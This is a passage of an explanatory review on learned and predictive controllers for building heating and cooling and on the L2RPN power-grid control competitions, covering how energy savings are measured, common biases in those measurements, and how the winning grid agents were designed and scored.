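Khabbazi and colleagues put typical savings much lower. They reviewed 104 papers and judged that 71% used methods that could make their savings unreliable. In the remaining papers, energy savings weighted by test length averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, while cost savings averaged 16% and 13%. These averages mostly describe MPC, since few of the tests used RL. Results from tests that control only a few rooms need particular caution, as the title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) suggests.

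### Whether RL reduces the work for each building

For a new house, Mulayim and colleagues estimate about nine days of engineering work for their MPC controller and six for RL. Both estimates include four days to install sensors. Fitting and tuning take the other five days for MPC, because engineers select special data for different parts of the model and adjust it by hand. They take only two days for RL, because most of the fitting is automatic.

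These are informed guesses, not measurements from a series of houses. The two-day figure comes from a deployment in a simulated building, and the RL project in Indiana reused the MPC project's sensors and heat-pump data. According to an earlier account of MPC work in a West Lafayette house, which Khabbazi and colleagues cite, each new installation would need 40 engineer-days. RL's three-day advantage is uncertain, and small compared with that figure.

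Saving that time also reduced accuracy. The MPC team later reused its software for summer cooling in the same house without manual tuning. This took only two days, but the model wasn't accurate enough to match the earlier savings. If RL's fitting is quicker mainly because the team accepted a less accurate model, MPC could be fitted faster in the same way.

Most other RL projects still need someone to build a simulator first. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) is meant to reduce that work with a benchmark that includes simulators that are quick to set up and data from various buildings. Ibex-RL avoided a separate simulator, but only because engineers had already built the form of the heat equation into it.

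### Limits and predictable starts

MPC's main advantage is that engineers can write limits directly into the planning problem. In one West Lafayette home, an MPC controller kept the house's total current below 100 amperes for 31 days. Khabbazi and colleagues note that most RL methods don't handle such limits easily, so researchers usually add penalties to the reward instead. BCOOLER is a partial exception, since it rejected actions it predicted would break a limit.

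This advantage is smaller for comfort. If a house is at 17°C and the heating can warm it by 2°C an hour, no plan can reach 20°C within the next hour. A controller with a strict 20°C minimum would find no acceptable action, so many MPC projects also use penalties for indoor temperature. In Indiana, both controllers had the same hard limits on heating power, and both penalised discomfort.

MPC also starts more predictably, because its model and rules are ready before it takes control, whereas the Indiana agent needed several days to stop choosing setpoints that were too cold. But Mulayim and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out some of the discomfort caused by setting up MPC. Turning the heating down to collect data, or adjusting a controller by trial and error, can bother occupants before the official test begins.

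For a house where engineers have time to tune the controller carefully, the evidence so far slightly favours MPC, which had the better comfort-adjusted estimate and fewer operational problems. The case for RL would be stronger if it could set itself up in thousands of homes with almost no labour, but neither Indiana controller comes close to that. One engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, which Mulayim and colleagues equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home.

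A simpler controller might be enough. In *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of summer cooling in a West Lafayette house. One controller needed only a comfort schedule, electricity prices, a limit on how fast the temperature should change, and a rough estimate of how slowly the house responds. With prices that varied by time of day, it saved $2.03, or 86.6% of the $2.35 saved by an ideal controller with a perfect model and forecasts. With a flat price, an even simpler version saved slightly more than the ideal controller, but only because it let the temperature stray briefly outside the comfort limits. The simulation assumed that the equipment followed its setpoints perfectly up to its maximum capacity, so savings in a real house could be lower. Even the ideal controller's savings of $2.35 a week would leave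 very little money for installation.

### Products for many buildings

Companies sell advanced controls for commercial buildings. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (2024) draws on a 2023 workshop where researchers, entrepreneurs and officials discussed the products then available. It argues that researchers could help most by demonstrating the business case. *From theory to practice*, by Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues, reports that even MPC, the older method, has not become mainstream in building operation.

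A company can describe RL, MPC or a forecasting model as "AI", so it is often unclear from a product's label which algorithm it uses. Phaidra and FLUIX say they use RL, but their results described earlier come from data centres. Trane's 2026 research on buildings uses MPC. Independent evidence about RL in occupied buildings comes mostly from academic trials at single sites. The review by Khabbazi and colleagues excludes white papers and technical reports, where companies often publish their results.

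One MPC study in that review gives an idea of what to expect outside research buildings. It covered an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school in four US cities, and the tests lasted 108 to 170 days. Installation and troubleshooting took up to three days of staff time. Results ranged from a 0.4% increase in energy use to an 8.9% saving, well below the 15% average saving for commercial buildings.

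## Measuring the savings

Reported savings vary partly because people measured them in different ways. A saving is the difference between the energy a building used and the energy it would have used under the old controller, in the same weather and with the same load. Meters can record only the first amount because, as Ali, Rehman and colleagues point out in *From Data to Valves* (2026), a building runs one control system at a time. Every savings figure therefore depends on an estimate of the second amount, called the baseline.

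### Estimating what the old controller would have used

The simplest method compares energy use before and after the change, but then a mild summer looks like a saving and a full hotel looks like a loss. Engineers therefore usually take records from the old controller and fit an equation that predicts each day's energy use from outdoor temperature and other conditions. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, give the adjusted saving in essentially this form:

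$$\text{saving} = \sum_{d}\left[f(X_d) - E_d\right]$$

Here $E_d$ is the measured energy use on day $d$ under the new controller, $X_d$ stands for that day's conditions, and $f$ is the equation fitted to the old controller's records. Suppose the old controller used 200 kWh a day plus 10 kWh for each degree above 18°C. On a 25°C day it would have used 270 kWh. If the new controller uses 240 kWh, it has saved 30 kWh, or 11%. Comparing that day directly with a 21°C day under the old controller, when energy use was 230 kWh, would show an increase of 10 kWh.

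The equation can only adjust for the conditions it includes. If a large tenant moves out a week after the new controller starts, the drop in energy use counts as a saving. Prediction errors also tend to persist from one day to the next. A holiday week, for example, can make seven predictions wrong in the same direction, so 30 days of data contain less information than 30 independent measurements. Gondian and Thiery cite an earlier test on real commercial buildings in which the best method's 95% interval for annual energy use contained the true figure only 71% of the time. Changes in some of those buildings between the two periods may explain some of the misses, but such changes can also occur when comparing a building before and after a new controller.

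An accurate baseline is also not evidence of a saving. In one hotel, Ali and colleagues' baseline equation came within 0.07% of actual energy use over 46 days of data not used to build it. But their RL agent has run only in "shadow mode", calculating valve commands that nobody carries out, so it has not changed the hotels' energy use. The team claims no savings.

Some researchers instead simulate the old controller in a computer model of the building. In the field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, energy savings against simulated baselines averaged 34% in homes and 23% in commercial buildings, compared with 23% and 17% against measured ones. This is only weak evidence that simulated baselines inflate savings, because the two groups contain different buildings and the 34% average comes from just four tests. Such a bias is plausible, though, because building models are often wrong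 by as much as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves, and researchers tune them by hand, so they could unintentionally make the old controller look wasteful.

### Switching back and forth

Alternating the two controllers, as BCOOLER's team did, makes the result depend less on any equation. If a tenant leaves halfway through, both controllers will have run with and without the tenant. Wang, Katipamula and colleagues (2013), in *Advanced Rooftop Control (ARC) Retrofit*, used this method on a larger scale, though not for RL. They switched 66 rooftop heating and cooling units on eight buildings between old and new controls every day for about a year. The new controls cut the units' energy use by 57% on average, with an uncertainty of about 12% of the saving. The team still had to adjust for weather, because one controller can get more of the hot days by chance.

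A fixed schedule could also coincide with some other pattern in the building. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* proposes choosing the controller at random, for example each day. The test used two years of energy records from 639 buildings, with the calculated effect of a change in chilled-water temperature added. Compared with a before-and-after study, random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74% and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. Because no building actually ran the new control strategy, the test could not include software faults or complaints from occupants.

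The main error left after switching between controllers is carryover, in which heat or cold stored under one controller affects the next one's results. BCOOLER's team therefore excluded the two hours after each handover. Longer turns reduce this error but leave fewer turns to compare.

Running the controllers at the same time in identical buildings would avoid both weather differences and carryover, but identical buildings are rare. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), the four test houses had different batteries and solar panels, so a side-by-side test would have compared the houses as well as the controllers. The researchers instead rotated four energy-management systems, one of them based on RL, among the houses every day on a 48-day schedule. They switched at 15:00, when every battery was full, so that no system inherited a low battery, but the heat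 stored in a building's walls is harder to reset.

### One saving, several percentages

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if readers don't know what the percentage is a percentage of. Take an invented site that uses 1,000 kWh a day: 100 for cooling fans, 200 for chillers and other cooling equipment, and 700 for everything else. A new controller cuts fan energy by 20%. The saving for the whole site is the fans' share multiplied by the cut:

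$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02 = 2\%$$

Suppose a site uses 1,000 kWh, including 300 kWh for cooling, of which fans use 100 kWh. Saving 20 kWh on the fans cuts fan energy by 20%, cooling energy by 6.7% and the site's total by 2%. If the slower fans also make the chillers and other cooling equipment use 5% more, that adds 10 kWh and halves the real saving to 1% of the total, while the fan figure is still 20%. Google's 40% referred to cooling energy and Meta's 20% to supply-fan energy, so ranking them by size makes no sense.

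Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, make a similar conversion for a Danish trial that cut whole-house energy costs by 9%. If heating and cooling made up about half of those costs, the cut was about 18% of the heating and cooling bill. Readers who compared the 9% with another study's 18% saving on heating and cooling would wrongly conclude that the results differed.

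Leaving equipment out of the measurement can greatly overstate savings. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) examined a schedule that turned off a building's heating at night and supplied air at the outdoor temperature to avoid cooling it. An analysis that ignored the fans would have put energy use at nearly zero. With all the equipment included, the estimated saving was 1.16 megawatt-hours a day, which was not statistically distinguishable from no saving.

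*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites a review in which savings ranged from 2 to 89% for machine learning and from 5 to 90% for simpler search methods. Because these ranges are so wide and the baselines and boundaries differ, the figures can't show which method is better. None of the 28 control studies in the paper's own sample counted water use, although a cooling tower can save electricity by evaporating more water. This count is based on abstracts, so it may have missed some studies that did. In August 2026 the Uptime Institute warned that reported savings from AI cooling may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

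### Heat from the room next door

A similar boundary problem arises when researchers control a few rooms in a larger building and report savings for those rooms alone. In winter, a controller may save energy by letting its room get colder. Heat then flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heaters have to work harder. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Arash Khabbazi and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University calculate the size of this error. For one controlled zone with one neighbour, when energy prices change slowly, the relative error is

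$$e = \frac{\text{apparent saving} - \text{true saving}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat that flows between the two zones for each degree of difference in temperature, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the corresponding figure for the controlled zone and the outdoors.

In their example, the controlled zone is one quarter of a small building. Its inside and outside walls have the same area, but the outside walls insulate twice as well, so the zone exchanges 90 watts per degree with its neighbour ($\alpha_{12}$) and 45 with the outdoors ($\alpha_{10}$). If the zone is 1°C colder, it loses 45 watts less to the outdoors and gains 90 watts from its neighbour. Its heating can drop by 135 watts, but the neighbour's has to rise by 90. The building therefore saves only 45 watts, and the controlled zone's meter overstates the saving by 200%.

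Khabbazi and Kircher then simulated five very cold days in Indiana, with an advanced controller in that quarter and ordinary control everywhere else:

| Heating cost | Ordinary control | Advanced control in one quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

The real saving is $0.62, so the apparent saving of $1.83 overstates it by 195%. The percentage also depends on whose bill is counted, since an 18% cut in one zone's bill is a 1.5% cut in the building's. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole saving is fictitious, because neighbouring rooms supply all the heat that the room's own heater no longer provides.

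The simple ratio can overstate the error when prices vary. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a 90-day heating season in a two-storey house with MPC on the ground floor only. The ratio of the two heat flows predicted an error of about 190%. With a heat pump and a flat electricity price, the actual error was 185%. When the price varied by time of day, an apparent saving of $103 was really $62, an error of only 65%. About two-thirds of that true saving came from heating the floor while electricity was cheap, which adds to the true saving without adding to the error. If $r$ is the saving from shifting heat to cheaper hours divided by the saving from lower temperatures, the error becomes

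$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}/\alpha_{10}}{1+r}$$

Both papers rely on simulations that share the theorem's assumptions, and nobody has yet checked the formula in a real building. But the mechanism is basic physics, and the field results are consistent with it. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the tests covered only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow. Energy savings averaged 27% in tests on part of a commercial building and 13% in whole-building tests.

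Researchers can avoid the problem by metering the whole building. They can also correct for it using room temperatures and estimates of how easily heat passes through the walls, although those estimates are hard to get right.

### Weak baselines and short trials

Any new controller looks good in a building that was badly run before. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* reports a remark by Filip Jorissen, co-founder of the building-controls company BuilTwins, that the main driver of savings is "how bad the original control was". Fixing stuck air dampers and clogged filters can save a lot of energy without any new algorithm. As an invented example, suppose a plant uses 100 units of energy. Engineers reduce this to 90 by repairing and retuning the plant, and an RL agent then reduces it to 85. The owner has saved 15%, but the agent saved 5 of the remaining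 90 units, or 5.6%.

The large saving that Wang and colleagues measured came mostly from fans. The old controls ran them at full speed whenever a unit was on, and the new ones slowed them to 40% when the building needed only ventilation. If an RL agent had replaced the old controls, researchers could have credited it with a saving that a few fixed rules can achieve. This has happened with MPC at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where a controller cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40% over 31 days of mostly mild weather. The laboratory's engineers then wrote simple rules that adjusted the supply air to the outdoor temperature, and got much of the same saving.

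Short trials can also favour the new controller by leaving out energy used after they end. A controller that lets a building cool down draws on heat already stored in its walls and furniture. If the trial ends after two days, the old controller has to replace that heat, and the energy this takes is not counted. Among tests with measured baselines that controlled all or most of a building, those shorter than a week reported average energy savings of 57% in homes and 41% in commercial buildings, compared with 22% and 15% in longer tests. There were only four short tests in each group, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Khabbazi and colleagues expect stored heat to matter for no more than a few days, so a month-long trial would mostly remove this bias, though it would still miss most of the year's weather.

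### Which results reach the public

Choosing which results to publish can make savings look larger than they are. If ten sites each truly saved 5%, with a typical measurement error of 5 percentage points, the best of the ten results would be about 13% on average. A company that published only that result would overstate its savings, even though the measurement was real.

It is hard to tell how common this is. In the 53 tests that Khabbazi and colleagues considered reliable, the worst result was a 0.4% increase in energy use. Advanced control may rarely fail badly, or researchers may not have published their poor results. Only 9% of the papers in the review gave confidence intervals for their savings, so readers often can't tell whether a saving was due to chance.

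Google, Meta, Phaidra and FLUIX all reported on their own systems. They know their equipment better than outsiders do, and large operators have good reason to want accurate figures for their own use. But they choose which sites, dates and baselines to publish. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* recommends that neutral third parties measure savings, including those reported by academic researchers, because researchers benefit from striking results.

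### What a convincing test would contain

These problems suggest a fairly specific design for a test of a learned controller:

1. Engineers repair faults and tune the existing rules first, and the tuned rules become the baseline.
2. Before the test starts, the team publishes its main measure, the length of the trial and its rules for excluding data. People with no stake in the result do the analysis. Elmér, in *A measurement-and-verification-firewalled living lab in an occupied single-family home*, describes a home-heating project designed to keep the running controller from contaminating the measurements that judge it.
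3. The controllers take turns in random order, with turns long enough to limit carryover. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week and ideally a month or more, but a claim about annual savings needs hot, cold and mild weather.
4. Meters cover the whole building or site, including fans, pumps and neighbouring rooms. The team also reports water use, temperatures and any breaches of limits.
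5. The result includes all the time assigned to the learned controller, even when the fallback controller had to take over. An agent that saves 10% while running, but runs only 80% of the time, saves about 8%.
6. The team reports the saving in kilowatt-hours and as a share of the site's total, with a confidence interval, and adds the cost of installing and maintaining the controller. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave any information about such costs or the practical difficulties behind them.

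None of the RL trials described so far meets all six conditions. The BCOOLER trial comes close on the baseline and the alternation, but the developers measured their own system, left out the buildings' fans and did not cover a full year.

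## Training agents to run a simulated grid in the L2RPN competitions

Transmission operators can't easily compare two controllers by alternating them on the real system, as the owner of a chiller plant can, because a bad decision could black out a whole region. Kelly and colleagues point out that an RL agent can't learn by trial and error on the physical network either. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which teams train agents on a simulated grid and submit them for testing on scenarios they have not seen. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE developed.

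### One five-minute step in Grid2Op

Grid2Op advances in steps of five minutes, so a week-long scenario has 2,016 of them. At each step the agent receives a complete description of the grid, including the flow on every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every substation and all the connections between them. It also gets a short forecast of supply and demand. It can then do nothing or act in one or more of these ways, depending on the edition:

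- connect or disconnect a line;
- rearrange the connections inside a substation;
- change the output of power plants, which includes curtailment, meaning that a wind or solar farm produces less than it could;
- charge or discharge batteries.

By default, the agent may rearrange only one substation and switch only one line per step, and it must wait before changing the same substation or line again. Before acting, it can use a built-in function that simulates an action and returns the grid's expected state at the next step.

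A line's loading is its flow divided by its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues give Grid2Op's default rules. Grid2Op disconnects a line if its loading stays above 100% for a third step in a row, or immediately if it exceeds 200%. The line then has to stay disconnected for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. The run ends as soon as any consumer or generator loses its connection to the grid, even if the rest of the network still works.

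### Splitting a substation to relieve a line

Suppose two lines run from the same source to a substation that serves two loads, one of 85 megawatts (MW) and one of 65. Each line can carry 90 MW. The first has a reactance of 1 and the second a reactance of 2, where reactance measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. Inside the substation, lines and loads connect to busbars, which are heavy metal conductors. With the busbars joined, the 150 MW divides in inverse proportion to reactance:

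$$P_1 = 150 \times \frac{2}{1+2} = 100 \text{ MW}, \qquad P_2 = 150 \times \frac{1}{1+2} = 50 \text{ MW}$$

The first line is at 111% of its limit. If the agent does nothing and demand stays the same, Grid2Op disconnects that line at the third overloaded step. The second line then has to carry all 150 MW, which is 167% of its limit, and it disconnects too. Both loads lose power within half an hour.

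The agent can instead split the busbars so that the first line feeds only the 85 MW load and the second feeds only the 65 MW load. This brings the loadings to 94% and 72% without changing any power plant's output. Redispatch could also solve the problem. If a generator at the substation supplied 18 MW, the lines would carry 88 and 44 MW, but the operator would have to pay for the change.

However, splitting the busbars makes the supply less secure. While they are joined, losing the first line overloads the second, but both loads keep their power for two steps, which gives the agent time to try something else. After the split, losing the first line cuts off 85 MW at once and ends the run. An agent that only minimises the highest loading at the next step will still choose the split.

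This substation has few possible arrangements. For a substation with $n$ connected elements, of which $m$ are not lines, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of usable arrangements on two busbars as

$$2^{n-1} - (2^{m} - 1)$$

The first term counts every way to divide the elements between two interchangeable busbars. The second subtracts the arrangements that leave loads or generators on a busbar without a line. Here $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so there are $8 - 3 = 5$ arrangements. A hub with 17 elements would have up to 65,536. Large hubs therefore affect the number of actions more than the number of substations does. The competitions' 14-substation grid has 150 to 178 such actions, depending on the version. The 36-substation grid has 66,810, and the 118-substation grid has only about 6,000 more.

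### How the organisers score an agent

Since late 2020, the main score has combined the cost of energy lost as heat in the lines, the cost of redispatch and battery use, and the value of the electricity that consumers don't receive after a blackout (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*). The blackout cost is by far the largest. The organisers convert the total so that an immediate blackout scores −100 and an agent that never acts scores 0. An agent gets 80 for finishing the scenario and up to 100 if it also cuts operating costs.

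The final score is an average over many scenarios. An agent that finishes three out of four scores 60 if it matches the do-nothing agent in the last one, but 35 if it causes an immediate blackout there.

Doing nothing is a serious baseline because a grid's normal arrangement is safe most of the time. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) found that doing nothing worked much better than taking random actions in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*.

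### From 14 substations to 118

| Edition | Substations | What was new | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | First edition, switching only | Geirina and LearningRL |
| Mid-2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | KAIST |
| Late 2020, robustness | 36 | Attacks on lines, redispatch | Baidu |
| Late 2020, adaptability | 118 | Unfamiliar energy mixes, redispatch | Baidu |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | A team that built on Baidu's agent |
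| 2022 | 118 | Batteries, almost no fossil power | enliteAI |
| 2023, Paris region | 118 | Separate actions in three zones | Disputed |

The 2019 edition attracted 100 participants, about 15 of them very active. One winning agent, from the power-systems group Geirina, used a learned policy to suggest actions and then simulated them before choosing. The other, from a team called LearningRL, relied on its learned policy alone. Both finished all ten test scenarios, which lasted one to three days. Marot and colleagues calculated an "oracle" score for each scenario by searching thousands of arrangements with full knowledge of the future. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle 100, the Geirina agent averaged about 72, and a program based on a grid expert's rules averaged about 43. A set of month-long scenarios was harder, and the Geirina agent failed 5 times, the expert program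 9 times and the LearningRL agent 11 times.

In late 2020 the organisers added an opponent, a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, compared agents on the 36-substation grid with and without it:

| Agent | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, late 2020 | 71.2 | 61.1 |
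| Huawei, late 2020 | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| State Grid of China, late 2020 | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Baidu, mid-2020 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The mid-2020 agent trained without an opponent and lost two-thirds of its score under attack. The late-2020 agents trained with attacks and scored higher than it did, even in tests without attacks. This suggests that training with attacks helps, but the agents also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate its effect.

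More than 300 people took part in the late-2020 edition. Baidu won the robustness track with a score of 59.3, ahead of Huawei with 46.9. Baidu also won the adaptability track, where renewables supplied a varying share of the power, with 51.1. In 9 of the 24 robustness scenarios, none of the leading agents reached the end. The organisers judged that switching alone could have been enough to complete four of these and that three needed redispatch as well. The other two looked almost impossible with the available actions.

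Baidu's agent handled one difficult scenario in a way that Marot and colleagues call super-human. At 6 a.m. on a simulated December day, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one region. As demand rose over the next four hours, the agent took 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five that worked only in combination. The organisers say people struggle to analyse combinations of more than three. The agent then failed after another attack, which the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. But they also list this scenario as one of two unfinished ones that looked nearly impossible, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement.

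The 2022 edition was set in an imagined French energy system of 2050, with less than 3% of electricity from fossil fuels and seven batteries on the grid. The organisers' RL agent, which could only reconnect lines, curtail renewables and use batteries, scored 26.8. enliteAI, a company in Vienna, won the competition. Its code page, *maze l2rpn 2022 submission*, lists a score of 70.3 on 52 practice scenarios, which differ from those in the final test.

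Two competitions ran in 2023. One, which TU Delft announced in *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023), was only for students and researchers in the Netherlands. RTE and the Paris region organised the other, which also scored agents on how well they avoided curtailing renewables and warned of situations they could not handle. In *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the software company Artelys reports that its agent won this second competition with a score of 64.96, ahead of rivals with 64.11 and 60.82. Van der Sar and colleagues rank Artelys second to a team they call LJN, but they list both teams under the Delft competition and may have confused the two. These appear to be the most recent editions, since a table of winning methods in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) ends in 2023.

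### Inside three leading agents

#### Huawei: from search to imitation to RL

Huawei's team built its 2020 agent in four stages, named after people in a school:

1. The Teacher waits for an overload, simulates every possible action and picks the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. The team kept only 208 actions that this search had used, about 0.3% of the total.
2. The Tutor runs the same search on those 208 actions and records which one it picks in each situation.
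3. The Junior is a neural network that learns to imitate the Tutor's choices.
4. The Senior starts as a copy of the Junior and improves through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The first stage makes the problem manageable, and the imitation stage gives RL a reasonable starting policy. The final agent uses its neural network to propose actions, then tests the best ones in the simulator before acting.

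The last stage addresses the search's weakness of looking only one step ahead. In the two-line example, the Tutor would split the busbars because that gives the lowest loading. An agent rewarded for surviving the whole week could learn that this arrangement often fails when the opponent attacks.

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) addresses this weakness in another way, by improving the search used for Huawei's agent. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the new search simulates each action with important lines missing, to find arrangements that would survive the loss of a line. This increased the number of useful actions from 208 to 508. The new search, a rule for returning to the normal arrangement, and some corrections to the code together raised the score from 46.9 to 49.1.

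#### Baidu: learning by trial and survival

The winning team from Baidu had no experience in the power sector. It used simple expert rules to narrow the agent's options to 1,000 actions. A neural network gave each action a probability, and the agent tested the most probable ones in the simulator and took the one that left the lines least at risk.

The team trained the network partly with an evolutionary method. Such methods generally make many slightly different copies of a network, run each through the task, and move the original towards the copies that do best. The team measured success by how long the agent kept the grid running. Marot and colleagues say other RL methods struggled because their estimates of future reward varied so much. The evolutionary method avoids that problem because it needs only the result of each run. The team added it in the last days of the competition, and it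 improved the score by about 10 points.

#### enliteAI: looking several steps ahead

The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go. The team first used brute-force simulation to narrow more than 70,000 switching actions to 2,000. During training, a neural network selected promising actions, and a tree search used the simulator to follow each one several steps ahead. The network then learned from the search results, which improved its later selections.

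A separate optimiser calculates redispatch without using the learned policy. The agent chooses switching over redispatch if switching solves the problem. If neither is enough alone, the agent calculates the best redispatch for each of the five best switching actions and chooses one of these combinations.

#### Rules for the quiet hours

All three agents rely heavily on hand-written rules. One rule keeps the learned policy inactive while every line is below a threshold, typically around 95% of its limit. Other rules reconnect lines as soon as possible, and many agents return substations to their normal arrangement when the grid is calm. Van der Sar and colleagues found hand-written rules in every solution they reviewed.

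These rules make learning easier because the policy doesn't have to learn to leave a stable grid alone. They also limit the damage the policy can do. Serré and colleagues found that their RL agents tended to change many generators at once, which broke the simulator's limits and ended runs early. They restricted the size of each action, and got the best results when the policy could act only if a line's loading was above 99%.

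### How much the learning contributes

Huawei's figures give the clearest breakdown of a leading agent's performance. The search over about 200 actions scored 40 to 45, the network that imitated it scored about 40, and the version with RL scored close to 50 in development. RL therefore raised the imitation network's score by up to ten points. But the final test score of 46.9 was only 2 to 7 points above the score of the search, which used no learning.

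Other results also suggest that a good search can achieve most of the winning agents' performance without learning. A program with no learning came second in the 2020 adaptability track with 49.3, less than two points behind Baidu, by simulating an ordered list of 200 actions. In 2021 the runner-up used a plain search to operate the grid. In 2022 neither second nor third place used a learned agent, and the second-placed team had tried RL without getting better results. The published comparison for enliteAI's agent is with redispatch alone. Adding the switching agent raised the survival rate from 75% to 82% and cut redispatch costs by 60%, but this measures the combined value of switching and learning.

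In 2023, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* called for much more systematic comparisons between methods. Van der Sar and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2025 on the 14-substation grid, using four-week scenarios. The PPO agents in the last column trained with attacks.

| Agent | Scenarios completed, no attacks | Average share of scenario survived, with attacks |
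|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.9% |
| Search over 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% |
| Standard PPO agent | 78.6% | 5.7% |
| PPO agent with the best settings combined | 94.0% | 8.6% |

No agent completed any scenario with attacks. The difficulty of the test may explain this more than weaknesses in the agents, because other researchers found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to run. Without attacks, one variant of the improved agent completed 97.8% of scenarios, slightly fewer than the search did.

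Giving the PPO agent only the line loadings raised completion from 78.6% to 92.8%. Letting it act only above 99% loading, instead of 95%, had almost the same effect. Changing the reward made little difference. But the results changed substantially when the team used different training settings, so these figures may not hold for other agents or larger grids.

The search did badly in 2019, when Marot and colleagues found that their version tended to get stuck in poor arrangements. The 2025 version acts only when a line's loading is above 95% and reconnects lines automatically, which may explain the improvement. If so, these two simple rules mattered more than the choice between search and RL.

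The learned policy's clearest advantage is speed. The search took about 370 milliseconds per decision, while the standard PPO agent took 2. This difference hardly matters on a small grid with five minutes between decisions. But the search tested only 133 actions, at about 2.8 milliseconds each. Even if simulating the 118-substation grid took no longer, testing all 73,000 of its arrangements would take more than three minutes, and testing every pair of actions would take months. A policy that picks out a few good candidates makes it practical to search several steps ahead.

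Such a policy can also be trained without RL. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a neural network learned by imitating simulations. It was trained on the simulated effect of every action, not just on which one was best, and it outperformed the leading RL agents on the 118-substation grid. Several RL agents also successfully reduced the number of actions they chose from. For example, *PowRL* (Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) combined RL with hand-written rules and a set of 240 actions, and topped the rankings on both 2020 versions of the 36-substation grid.

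### Trying the 2022 winner as a planner and adviser

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues tried to fit enliteAI's agent into the way operators already work. Operators solve most congestion in advance, using forecasts for the next day. They therefore split a simulated year into single days, turned off the attacks, and kept the roughly 245 days on which lines would become overloaded.

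They also added a setting, $\alpha$, that lets the operator choose between switching and redispatch. At 0 the agent uses only redispatch, and at 1 only switching. The table gives remaining congestion as a share of what would occur if nobody acted, and the other figures as shares of those under the redispatch-only or switching-only plan.

| $\alpha$ | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
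| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Plans that combined redispatch and switching worked best. At a setting of 0.5, the agent used about a fifth as much redispatch as the redispatch-only plan and left less congestion. Switching alone left far more congestion. The mix doesn't change smoothly with the setting, however. Moving from 0.25 to 0.5 replaces most of the redispatch with switching, so an operator would need to compare several plans rather than rely on the setting alone.

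The team then tested how switching-only plans would perform if the forecast was wrong by changing the wind power, which supplied about a quarter of the electricity. In two tests, they raised or lowered all wind output by 10%. In two others, they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, causing overloads that the team calls potentially disastrous.

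This risk doesn't show up in the average. If nine actions each reduce a line's loading by 10 percentage points and the tenth raises it by 80, loading still falls on average, but the tenth action could start a cascade. Fuxjäger and colleagues recommend checking each plan against several possible forecasts before using it. The tests excluded redispatch, which might have corrected some of the bad cases.

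For real-time control, the team built a prototype that monitors a simulated grid. When it predicts an overload, it searches for solutions and presents a ranked list in under three seconds. It also checks whether each solution would leave the grid secure after the loss of another element. A person then tests the options and confirms one. The prototype uses an agent trained to act alone as a decision-support tool, but the study didn't measure whether it improved operators' decisions.

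### What the simulation leaves out

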